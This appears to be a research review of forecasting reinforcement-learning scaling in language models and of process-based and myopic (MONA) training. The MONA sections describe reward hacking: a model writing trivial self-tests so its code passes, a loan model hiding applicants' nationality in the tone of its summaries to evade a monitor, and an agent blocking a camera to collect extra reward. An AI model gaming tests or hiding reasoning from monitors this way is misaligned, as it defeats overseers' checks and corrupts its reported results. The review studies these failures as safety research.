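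Khatri and colleagues aim to find out which recipes scale reliably, a more modest goal than forecasting each recipe precisely. They say that very robust fits would need hundreds or thousands of evaluations per run. An error that affects all the ceilings in the same way doesn't change how the recipes rank. But recipes with different midpoints are at different stages of their curves when a short comparison ends. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard run is at 1.6 times its midpoint and the large-batch run is at 0.37 times its own, so their estimated ceilings would not have similar errors.

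### Test your own run

How early the ceiling can be known depends partly on the ratio of the compute used so far to the fitted midpoint. The three fits in the first table stopped at ratios of 3.1, 3.8 and 4.6, so the method has a record of success in that range. Below 2, the bend is usually too slight to determine a ceiling. The exponent $B$ also matters, because a run reaches 90% of its gain at $9^{1/B}$ times its midpoint. This is 3.1 times for an exponent of 1.92, 3.6 times for 1.70, and 7.5 times for 1.09, the exponent for the code scores in the joint maths and code run.

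On this measure, the standard ScaleRL run needs about 8,000 GPU-hours before its estimated ceiling is reliable, and the large-batch run needs about 40,000. A laboratory might avoid half or more of a very long run this way, but a two-day trial wouldn't be enough to replace it.

The midpoint comes from the same fit as the ceiling, so a wrong ceiling also gives a wrong midpoint. Refitting the curve as the run grows therefore helps show whether the ceiling is settled. The fits can use scores up to 4,000, 5,700, 8,000 and 11,300 GPU-hours, with each endpoint about 1.4 times the previous one. The run has not yet determined the ceiling if the estimate moves by more than 0.02 between the last few fits, keeps moving in the same direction, or sits at the edge of the search grid. The same is true if the estimate changes noticeably when the curve is fitted against updates instead of GPU-hours.

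Another check is to fit a straight line and the S-curve to the first half of the data and compare how well they predict the second half. If the line does as well as the S-curve, the scores contain no usable evidence of a plateau, however closely the S-curve fits them.

An estimate of the ceiling can be steady and still be wrong. In the simplified model, the estimate stays at 94% while the pass rate climbs from 70% to 80%, but the true ceiling is 100%. When a run fails any of these checks, it is safest to forecast no further than twice the compute used so far and to report both laws' predictions as a range. If two recipes' ranges overlap at the planned budget, the short runs are not enough to tell which recipe is better, and the only way to find out is to train both for longer.

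## Recognise runs and scores that the curve does not describe

The checks above can show whether a run has gone far enough to reveal its ceiling, but only if the score follows a single smooth, rising curve. Some runs stay flat for a long time and then jump, some lose one skill while learning another, and some break down. Even when the validation score follows the curve, scores on other tests may not improve.

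### A flat stretch before a jump

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 0.1% of the time. The chance that a group of 16 solutions contains a correct one is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%. The model learns nothing from the other groups, because every solution in them is wrong. If all 48 problems in a batch are this hard, 46% of updates contain no correct solution. But each success makes the next one a little more likely, so progress speeds up.

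The simplified model of strategy choice in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* shows how abrupt the change might be. The table assumes that the probability of picking a valid strategy starts at 0.1% and reaches 50% after 10,000 GPU-hours, and that valid strategies always succeed.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1.6% |
| 4,000 | 0.17% | 2.7% |
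| 8,000 | 0.52% | 8% |
| 9,000 | 1.1% | 16% |
| 9,500 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 9,870 | 10% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 10,130 | 90% | nearly 100% |

Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% takes 88% of the time needed to reach 90%, while raising it from 10% to 90% takes less than 3%. Real runs are less regular, because luck determines when the first successes arrive. GRPO also gives extra weight to a lone success, which would shorten the flat early stretch but not remove it.

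*DELTA-Code* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports jumps like this on families of synthetic programming problems that the starting model could not solve even with many attempts. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy climbed abruptly to almost 100%. The paper explores several ways to make such problems learnable, including a warm-up stage with denser rewards. For example, if no program passes all ten tests but one passes three, a reward for each test passed gives training something to reinforce.

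A flat score alone can't show whether a jump is coming. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* used one of the DELTA problem families as an outside test. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 11.4% on it before training and 11.2% after 200 updates on maths. That could mean that maths training doesn't help with these problems or that it hasn't helped yet.

Fitting the log-sigmoid law to the first 4,000 GPU-hours of the invented run would give a useless estimate of the ceiling. With noise-free scores, the grid search of Khatri and colleagues would return a ceiling of 45% and a midpoint of 40,000 GPU-hours, the lowest ceiling and the latest midpoint it allows. The true values are 100% and 10,000. With real scores, sampling error could move the estimates almost anywhere on the grid. If the scores stayed constant, every ceiling on the grid would fit equally well, because a large enough exponent keeps the curve flat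 until after the last data point. A search with no lower limit on the ceiling could even return the starting score as the ceiling.

A fit at the edge of the grid is easy to notice, but the failure is harder to see when only some of the problems are stuck. Suppose that 80% of the validation problems level off at a pass rate of 61%, while the other 20% need a skill that the model almost never uses. The average then levels off at about 49%, and the fitted ceiling is steady, lies inside the grid and passes the earlier checks. If the model later learns the missing skill and solves 90% of those 20%, the average rises to about 67%.

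To catch this, a laboratory can track the share of groups with at least one success, separately for each type of problem. In the invented run, this share triples between 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, while the pass rate stays below 1%. A laboratory can also track the reciprocal of the pass rate, which falls almost in a straight line, from 1,000 at the start to 596 at 4,000 GPU-hours and 193 at 8,000. If extended, the line reaches zero close to the jump. This pattern is a property of the simplified model, so it is better used as a hint than as a forecast.

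Sampling 512 answers per problem instead of 16 raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 1.6% to 40%, but takes 32 times as much compute per problem. Cheng and colleagues tried sampling more answers on problems that their base model had failed in all 128 attempts. This increased the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, but lowered the average reward. A laboratory that tracked only the average would have missed the problems that the model was beginning to solve.

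### One skill can suppress another

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that the ranking of two models reversed twice as the training budget grew. They trained small agents to play Craftax, a game in which an agent explores, fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. The larger model did better at $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, the smaller one at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger one again at $10^{15}$.

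They suspect a quirk of the game is the cause. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level the door is already open, but it sits in the middle of a mountain, so fighting is easier to learn than reaching the door. The agents therefore learned to fight first and only later learned to enter the dungeon behind the door, which is worth more. They then stopped fighting because they no longer needed to.

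An agent that swaps one skill for another can reuse the same capacity, so a larger network has less of an advantage. The smaller network also processes more frames of the game for the same compute, twice as many if it needs half as many operations per frame. The success rates for individual achievements support this account. Up to $10^{14}$ operations, neither model had much success entering the dungeon, and at $3 \times 10^{14}$ the agents entered it while avoiding fights.

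Zheng and colleagues connect this to *Ray interference*, in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another early in training. They call their explanation a conjecture and didn't test it by changing the game's rules. One such test would be to lock the first door and see whether the swap disappears.

The double swap is a problem for any forecast from short runs. Between $10^{14}$ and $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, the smaller model moved from behind to ahead, so both the latest score and the trend favoured it. Anyone extrapolating from those two budgets would have chosen the wrong model for $10^{15}$. Comparing the models' ceilings or rates of improvement would not have helped, because their behaviour was changing.

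The trend was still useful over a wider range. Zheng and colleagues left out the budget of $10^{14}$ operations when fitting their rules for batch size and learning rate in Craftax, and fitted their rule for the best model size only to budgets of $10^{15}$ and above. That rule predicted the best model size at $10^{18}$ operations to within 3%. They could see the disturbance because they had trained at many budgets; with only two or three, it would have been hard to distinguish from the real trend.

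Language models show interference too, though in a different form. Cheng and colleagues trained on problems that the model initially solved 30–60% of the time. By the end of training, the pass rate on a noticeable share of these problems had fallen close to zero. Updates that helped on some problems had apparently hurt performance on others. At the same compute, groups of 128 answers gave a more even spread of pass rates than groups of 8.

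An average pass rate can hide interference between problems. Suppose that 100 problems all start at a pass rate of 45%. One recipe raises every problem to 60%. Another raises 80 of them to 75% and drops the other 20 to zero. Both average 60%, but the second can't get past 80% unless the lost problems recover. Interference can therefore make the average level off, either until a later jump or permanently.

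The choice of training problems also matters. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on problems that the model never solved at first, it lost much of its ability to solve easier ones. Replacing half of the hard problems with ones it solved 30–60% of the time prevented most of this loss and only slightly reduced its performance on the hard ones. Adding problems it solved 60–90% of the time didn't help, and sometimes made results worse.

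ScaleRL permanently removes easy problems from training. The results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that removing very easy problems does little harm, as long as enough moderately easy ones remain. But a laboratory that removes a problem no longer sees whether the model can still solve it. Retesting the model on a sample of the removed problems every so often would take little compute.

The sign to look for in the remaining problems is a growing number of them whose pass rate has fallen sharply since an earlier checkpoint. With 16 answers per problem, small changes in pass rate are mostly noise, but a drop from 8 correct answers to none is rarely chance.

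### Runs that break down

The log-sigmoid curve can rise or level off but can't fall, so it can't describe a run whose score drops when training becomes unstable. A good fit to the earlier part of the run doesn't predict the instability. Khatri and colleagues found that instability was often linked to *truncation*, where an answer reaches the length limit before it is finished.

Answers tend to get longer during training, so more of them can hit the length limit and be truncated. With 768 answers per batch, runs typically broke down when 10–15% of answers were truncated, and they didn't recover without intervention. Both the plain recipe and the DeepSeek version, which failed after about 6,000 GPU-hours, fit this pattern. The stable runs had much lower truncation rates.

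| Run | Truncated answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recipe, 768 answers per batch | Above 10% | Unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours |
| ScaleRL, 768 answers per batch | Below 5% for over 90% of training | Stable |
| ScaleRL, 2,048 answers per batch | Up to about 7% | Stable |
| ScaleRL, longer answers | Brief peak of about 4%, then below 2% | Stable |
| ScaleRL, Scout model | Below 2% | Stable |

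Khatri and colleagues attribute the breakdown to truncation leaving fewer usable answers, which makes the batch effectively smaller. This can't be the whole explanation, because truncating 15% of 768 answers leaves 653, and a ScaleRL run with only 512 answers per batch trained well enough to give a normal fit. It seems more likely that truncation disproportionately removes answers to hard problems, which tend to need longer solutions, or that truncation and instability both result from answers growing uncontrollably long. The evidence is a correlation, so lowering the truncation rate might not be enough to save a run.

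Truncation can also distort the score before the run breaks down. A solution that stops before its final answer can't be marked correct. Suppose the model would solve 58% of the validation problems with unlimited space, but 12% of its answers are cut off at the length limit. If those answers would have been correct as often as the rest, the measured pass rate is about 51%. A rising truncation rate can therefore flatten the curve and make the fitted ceiling too low while the model is still improving.

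Problem difficulty changes which safeguards work. Cheng and colleagues tested two common ones, a bonus for varied word choices and a penalty for drifting from the original model. On the easier problems, training without enough of the bonus tended to make the model's answers too uniform, and using both safeguards gave the best reward. On the hard problems, using both made training unstable, and using neither worked better. The bonus alone could make answers to hard problems erratic and very long. A recipe that was stable in a short run on easy problems may therefore become unstable on harder ones.

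Khatri and colleagues recommend closely watching the truncation rate, which is easy to record. On their figures, a rate above 5% with 768 answers per batch deserves attention, and 10% is a good reason to stop and investigate. These thresholds come mostly from one model and one length limit, so a steady rise is probably a more useful warning in other setups than any particular percentage.

### Gains that stay on the validation set

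A stable run can also follow its curve while the model gets no better at anything else. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, runs with smaller batches stalled on outside benchmarks in this way. Those models could have been learning habits that help only on problems from the collection used for both training and validation.

Repetition of the training problems doesn't explain the effect of batch size well. The 100,000 GPU-hour run used 128 problems per update for 7,400 updates, enough for about 18 passes through the training set. A standard 16,000 GPU-hour run makes about 10. The run with the larger batch therefore repeated the problems more often and still did better on outside tests. Khatri and colleagues also associate better generalization with less truncation, longer answers and a larger model, but they don't explain why batch size matters.

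Forecasts are less reliable on outside tests too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later maths scores followed the fitted curves well, while coding and planning scores were more erratic. Even within the fitted range, the S-curve explained 98% of the variation on the MATH500 benchmark during the maths run, but 88% on LiveCodeBench (coding) and 86% on ACPBench (planning). The coding fit was worse partly because the score rose by only about six points, so noise made up more of its variation.

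Adding coding problems to the training set didn't fix this, and the S-curve still explained only 87% of the variation on LiveCodeBench. Yet when Khatri and colleagues trained on maths and code together, their forecasts worked for both. They validated on coding problems from the same source as the training problems, so the difficulty is in forecasting scores on problems from other sources, and not necessarily in forecasting coding.

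Some abilities get worse while the maths score improves. The table shows scores from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* for two models before and after the same maths training.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
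| WildJailbreak (refusal accuracy) | 29.4% → 21.0% | 27.3% → 25.6% |

Planning improved in one model and got worse in the other, and tool use did the reverse. Refusal accuracy fell in both, by more than eight points in Qwen. No fit to the maths scores could have predicted these changes, so each ability that matters needs its own test during the short runs. If an outside score stops rising while the validation score continues, extrapolating the validation curve says little about whether more training is worthwhile. (Whether either score measures what the designers want is a separate problem.)

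### Better single answers, fewer solvable problems

*Coverage*, or Pass@N, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. For a problem with a pass rate of $r$, the chance of this is

$$1 - (1-r)^N$$

and averaging over all the problems gives Pass@N. With a large $N$, coverage depends mostly on whether the model has any real chance on its hardest problems.

Suppose a model has pass rates of 30% on one problem and 1% on another. The average is 15.5%, and in 1,024 attempts at each, the model will almost certainly solve both at least once. If training then raises the first pass rate to 70% and lowers the second to zero, the average more than doubles to 35%, but coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, falls from about 100% to 50%.

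Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, with gains when the model had few attempts and losses when it had many. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports the same pattern on several benchmarks but the opposite on others. These are its results for Qwen3-14B-Base before and after maths training.

| Benchmark | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
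| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| CodeContests (coding) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Most of the changes in coverage are small. Coverage fell by two problems on AIME 2024 and by six out of 500 on MATH500, and rose by two problems on AIME 2025. The largest change was the increase on BoxNet, where the model rarely succeeded at first. Gemma's coverage on BoxNet also rose, from 16% to 30%, even though its single-answer score fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. The evidence that reinforcement learning generally reduces coverage is therefore weak, but the evidence that the pass rate doesn't predict coverage is good.

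A change in strategies could explain movement in both directions. Coverage falls if training concentrates on a strategy that fails on certain problems, and rises if training makes a rare but useful strategy more common. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared 16 answers from the base model with 16 from the maths-trained model on each of 240 questions, using a language model to label the strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used one of them, binary search, in all 16 answers.

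In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model also used strategies that were missing from the base model's answers to the same question. This doesn't show that training created those strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

Lost coverage can limit later training, because training can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes finds. The loss also matters if users will sample many answers and check them automatically. Measuring coverage in full, with 1,024 attempts at each of 1,000 validation problems, would take about a million answers, 64 times as many as a standard evaluation. A sample of 100 problems with 256 attempts each takes only 25,600 answers and would be enough to detect a large loss. The sample should include many of the hardest problems, since easy ones hardly affect coverage.

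### A relative score is easier to extrapolate

Sometimes the score itself causes the irregularity. In Craftax, a newly learned skill can bring a sudden large reward, so the mean reward per game doesn't rise smoothly with progress. Zheng and colleagues therefore converted the results into Elo ratings.

Zheng and colleagues' agents don't play each other, so they simulated matches by running every agent on the same 1,024 reserved versions of the game. In each pair, the agent with the higher reward on a version wins that match, and a tie counts as half a win for each. A standard statistical model turns the win rates into ratings, with a randomly acting agent fixed at zero. An agent rated 200 points above another wins about 76% of their matches.

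A log-linear law fitted to the best ratings at budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations predicted ratings at $10^{18}$ that were 41 points too high in Starpilot, a shooting game, and 44 too low in Craftax. Each error is equivalent to about six percentage points in win rate. The same kind of law for mean reward extrapolated much worse in both games, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the original data well.

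At $10^{19}$ operations, an extrapolation factor of 100, the predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. This forecast extends much further than any verified for the S-curve on language models, but the agents were much smaller. The errors suggest that progress was slowing. In Craftax, the rating rose by about 100 points over the last tenfold increase in compute, less than half the 224 that the law predicts. If progress keeps slowing, the error will keep growing with more compute.

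Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win. An agent that beats another by one point on 70% of the versions and loses by 50 points on the rest gets the higher rating despite a much lower mean reward. Ratings also depend on which agents are in the comparison, so a rating from one laboratory means little in another. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has no direct connection to the task and may be less informative where the rewards themselves have an important meaning. When they claim a record in Craftax, they give the benchmark score, 54.0% against a previous best of 20.6%.

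For maths problems with one right-or-wrong answer each, Elo would add very little. If two models have pass rates $a$ and $b$, the first model's win rate, counting ties as half, is always

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

so a model at 60% has a win rate of 55% against a model at 50%, whichever problems they solve. The rating contains no information that the two pass rates didn't already provide. It could contain more if each model answered every problem 16 times and the higher share of correct answers won, because small but consistent gains on many problems would then count heavily.

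A laboratory could use such a rating to compare recipes whose raw scores move in jumps. It would still need the pass rate to judge whether the highest-rated recipe is good enough, or how much performance it would lose by choosing a different one.

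## What is known about the cost of process-based and myopic training

The published evidence seems to conflict on how much rewarding single steps reduces capability, partly because people use "process supervision" for methods that create quite different incentives.

### Who looks ahead

The methods differ in how often they give rewards, how far back they assign credit for a reward, and who judges whether a step will help later. Let $r_i$ be the reward for step $i$ in an answer with $T$ steps.

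| Training method | Credit for step $i$ | Source of foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | The final score | Later results |
| Step rewards, summed | $r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$ | Later results |
| Myopic, without approval | $r_i$ | None |
| Myopic, with approval | $r_i$ plus the step's expected later value, as an overseer judges it | The overseer |

Summed step rewards are *dense*, meaning that feedback arrives throughout the answer, but the training is still far-sighted. Suppose that each reward is the change in the estimated chance of a correct answer, $r_i = p_i - p_{i-1}$. When the later rewards are added in, the middle terms cancel:

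$$\sum_{j=i}^{T}(p_j - p_{j-1}) = p_T - p_{i-1}$$

$p_T$ is the final result, 1 or 0, and $p_{i-1}$ was fixed before step $i$, so the step gets credit for the outcome relative to how promising the answer looked before it. This can speed up learning by removing noise, but the best strategy and the best way to cheat are the same as under outcome-based RL.

Myopic optimisation keeps only $p_i - p_{i-1}$, so its effect depends on how $p_i$ is estimated. If $p_i$ is the average final result over many of the model's own continuations after step $i$, training still favours any step that leads to high scores, including the first half of a hack. If an overseer estimates $p_i$ by thinking about the step, the step earns credit only for benefits the overseer can foresee.

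### The MONA objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, gave this last combination its name, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the method looks for the policy $\pi$ (the rule by which the model chooses actions) that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i))\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the expected rewards from all later steps. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues cut each attempt into one-step pieces, add $r^A$ to the reward if the reward doesn't already include it, and run a standard policy-gradient update.

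They define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that has a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. The convenient deletions in the sales-figures example are the first half of such a strategy.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with a causal diagram. Training gives an agent an incentive to control something if a path leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in the objective. MONA doesn't count later rewards, so no such path runs through later situations. The paths to the current reward and approval remain, so the agent still gains from making an action look better than it is. For example, MONA does nothing to stop a chatbot from flattering its user within one reply.

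The proof concerns incentives, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A hack might look best to the overseer at every step, or a model might still pursue goals from earlier training. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge both possibilities in *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a post about the paper. Their case depends on the assumption that single steps are easier to evaluate and less dangerous than long plans.

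### Tests written by the model they test

In the first of three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write ten test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A second model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The code earned a reward for the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The experiment used 649 problems and ten random seeds per method. Myopic and ordinary training received the same feedback, but only ordinary training passed the code's reward back to the test-writing step.

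After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but MONA's code did much better on high-quality held-out tests. The paper reports these scores as curves, without final figures.

MONA avoided this hack because easier tests earned no extra reward. The overseer didn't prevent it, since ten copies of a correct test get full marks for validity and correctness. The rating therefore did little to teach the model good coverage, and the more varied tests probably came partly from habits it already had.

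The coding improvement is also hard to generalise, because MONA training may have partly restored ability that Gemini already had. Gemini was well trained on similar problems, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

### Loan decisions

The second experiment has an exact answer for how much a safe policy can score. A model summarises a loan application, then sees only its own summary and accepts or rejects the loan. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The data are rigged so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's income minus expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality is

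$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The ordinary agent scored close to 1, which it could do only by using nationality. MONA scored about 0.4. Both had monitor penalties below 0.002 out of 1, so the monitor caught almost nothing. When the team switched the nationality on an application and nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but MONA's didn't. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

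The monitor may not have caused the hiding. The team once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, and the result was almost the same. *MONA three month later* suggests that ordinary safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality.

The MONA agent did learn something here. When a frozen copy of the original model made decisions from the MONA agent's summaries, it earned only about half as much as the agent. The gain came in the second step, where the immediate reward was informative. In the first step, the agent had almost nothing to learn from because the penalty was always close to zero.

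Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's judgement with a trial run, in which a frozen model read the summary and made the decision, and its score was used as the approval. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model. This matches the algebra above and rules out a popular way of producing step rewards with few resources.

### A blocked camera

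The third experiment uses a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and collect two rewards instead of one. The intended reward would be +1 for the first box and −1 for the second. The team used the value of each state under a policy that does the task as intended as the approval signal, sometimes with random noise added.

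*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises the released data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. The scores in the last row of the table follow from these rates, apart from a small time penalty.

| Experiment | Proxy, ordinary | Proxy, MONA | True objective, ordinary | True objective, MONA |
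|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Higher | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Loans | Near 1 | About 0.4 | Uses nationality | Doesn't use nationality |
| Camera | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

MONA also removed the hack from an agent that started out always hacking, in about as many steps as an agent needed to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changed the agent's incentive, not only which strategies it happened to try.

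All three tasks were built so that the proxy reward and the true objective diverge, so they are a poor guide to how much MONA reduces capability on ordinary work. On a task with a reliable checker, ordinary training would score the same on both measures, and MONA could at best match it. A reader of the post asked for tests on tasks not chosen to be hackable. The team replied that it had tried more realistic settings but struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning working on language models, and had since moved on. A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in auctions, produced no stable hack even under ordinary training, so it couldn't show whether MONA helps.

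### Extensions since 2025

Heath's paper is the only published extension found that trains agents with MONA. It confirms the contrast between 91.5% and 0.0% using the released data, without a full rerun, so it checks the reported results more than it replicates them.

The new part of Heath's work replaces exact approval with learned approval. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best run had no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour, which, taken at face value, is a very large loss of capability.

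The run with learned approval lasted 1,536 training steps, while the reference run with exact approval lasted about a million. The 88-point gap could therefore reflect worse approval, roughly 650 times less training, or both, and these figures don't show whether learned approval limits final performance or only slows learning. Heath attributes the result to too little training and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most configurations also used a single seed.

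The design has another weakness as a test of MONA because one of the classifiers is a hacking detector, and MONA's attraction is that it should work when nobody can detect the hack.

*Do models say what they learn?* trains models with ordinary reinforcement learning on a variant of the loan task. It is relevant to how models hide their reasons, but not to the cost of MONA.

### Step feedback as a way to raise scores

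There is far more evidence on step feedback as a way to make models better at maths. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on school maths. Its best results improved on the previous best, lowering final-answer error from 16.8% to 12.7% and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. Outcome feedback was enough for a low final-answer error and needed fewer labels. Step feedback, or a learned approximation of it, mainly helped to reduce faulty reasoning.

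*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step feedback on harder problems. The team trained a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution, and used it to choose the best of many sampled solutions. This method solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test. The result shows that step labels are better for training a model to choose among solutions. It doesn't show that they are a better signal for training the solver, because the team didn't use the reward model to train the solver by reinforcement learning.

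OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* presented process supervision as a safety method that also improves performance, a "negative alignment tax", but cautioned that this might not hold beyond maths. In a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, a reader objected that the experiments measured capability and linked it to safety only by analogy. The objection is right about reward hacking because, as the cancelling terms show, a model trained on summed step rewards can have all the same incentives as one trained on outcomes.

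The step labels were expensive to collect. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) reports that people made 800,000 step judgements on 75,000 solutions, or about 11 per solution. For around 95% of the data, the researchers selected convincing wrong answers so that annotators spent their time where the current model was weakest.

Later work mostly avoids human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, which continues the solution several times from each step and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. For a solution of ten equal steps, with eight continuations from each of the first nine, this generates as much text as 36 full solutions. However, this kind of approval allowed the hack to return in the loan experiment, so a developer who wants MONA's protection has to pay for judgement of the steps instead.

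The DeepSeek-R1 team tried process reward models and dropped them. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human ones didn't scale. The team also expected a learned step judge to lead to reward hacking and to need retraining, and considered its benefits too small for the extra computation. These are good reasons for a laboratory with reliable answer checkers to reward outcomes instead, but they are much less informative about tasks that no program can check.

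Two other papers reported better results from dense rewards. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) rewarded each step according to how much it raised the chance that a separate model would finish correctly. It reported five to six times better sample efficiency than with rewards for outcomes alone, and more than 6% higher accuracy. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, a method that learns token-level rewards from final answers. PRIME matched the training reward of its outcome-only baseline with 40% as many updates and finished with a training reward 6.9% higher.

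Both comparisons measured speed directly, but the higher final scores could reflect either speed or a higher ceiling. Both papers came before the log-sigmoid law of October 2025.

| Work | Source of step feedback | Evidence on speed | Evidence on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | People, or a learned imitation | None | Final error rates only |
| Lightman and colleagues | People | None, as the solver wasn't trained with it | None |
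| Setlur and colleagues | Trial continuations | 5 to 6 times fewer samples | Ambiguous |
| PRIME | Learned from final answers | 2.5 times fewer updates | Ambiguous |
| Farquhar and colleagues | An overseer that doesn't see results | Training curves | Exact in the loan and camera tasks |
| Heath | Learned classifiers | Very short runs | None |

Only the last two rows are about myopic training. The favourable results above them come from dense rewards in maths, so a developer can't assume they also hold for MONA.

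### Less noise, faster learning

The argument that process-based training speeds up learning is strongest for long tasks. Suppose an agent trained with GRPO takes 20 turns to complete a task, and only two of them affect the result. GRPO gives the other 18 the same credit or blame, which averages out over many attempts but adds noise to every update. If all the turns contribute equally to the noise, leaving those 18 out of the update cuts its variance to a tenth, so the agent needs a tenth as many attempts for an equally precise update.

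*Drowning in Routine* (2026) studies how this effect depends on the number of turns that involve a real decision. The saving in practice should be smaller than the simple calculation suggests, because on many routine turns the model gives its tokens a probability close to 100%, and such tokens hardly affect the update.

Several recent methods for agents assign credit more finely. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) ranks whole attempts by their outcomes and learns step rewards from the ranking. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) compares similar steps across attempts and reports consistent gains, mainly on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These methods still take their signal from the final result, so their success supports dense credit but doesn't show how much performance, if any, myopic training loses.

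*PROVE* (2026) comes closer to myopic training. It trains pairs of agents that exchange messages, submit verdicts and write private reflections over a series of episodes. A verdict gets only its own reward, a message gets the average reward of the two verdicts in that episode, and a reflection gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. GRPO then compares each turn only with the same turn in other attempts, so a correct rejection is reinforced even if the rest of the attempt was collusive. As in myopic training, credit is short-range, reaching at most one episode ahead, but it depends on what happened rather than on the kind of approval MONA uses.

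Myopic training can also reduce noise in the reward by removing the signal. In the loan task, the reward for MONA's summary step had very little noise because it was almost constant. Whether a myopic recipe learns faster depends on how informative the overseer's rating is, and nobody appears to have measured that for language models on an ordinary task.

### A strategy that the overseer can't see

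The argument for a lower ceiling starts from move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought it was a blunder. An overseer rating each move would have scored it low, and a myopic learner would have stopped playing moves like it. More training wouldn't help, because the learner would only become more likely to choose what the overseer prefers.

Such losses might add up on long tasks. If the overseer misses the better option in 5% of steps, and each miss multiplies the chance of success by 0.9, the average chance of success falls to about 95% of its best possible value over ten steps and to about 61% over a hundred.

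This calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, but many aren't. A reply in the discussion of the post on managed myopia describes an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, it can see the mistake at the next step and approve going back. The agent wastes some time but still books the table. On tasks where errors are easy to undo, myopic training might reduce efficiency but barely change the success rate.

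The overseer also doesn't have to be as skilled as the model. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval gives the exact value of each step under some expert's policy, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert from every situation, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward. If the expert's policy is perfect, MONA finds a perfect policy too. So poor foresight by the overseer, rather than myopia itself, lowers the best performance the method can reach.

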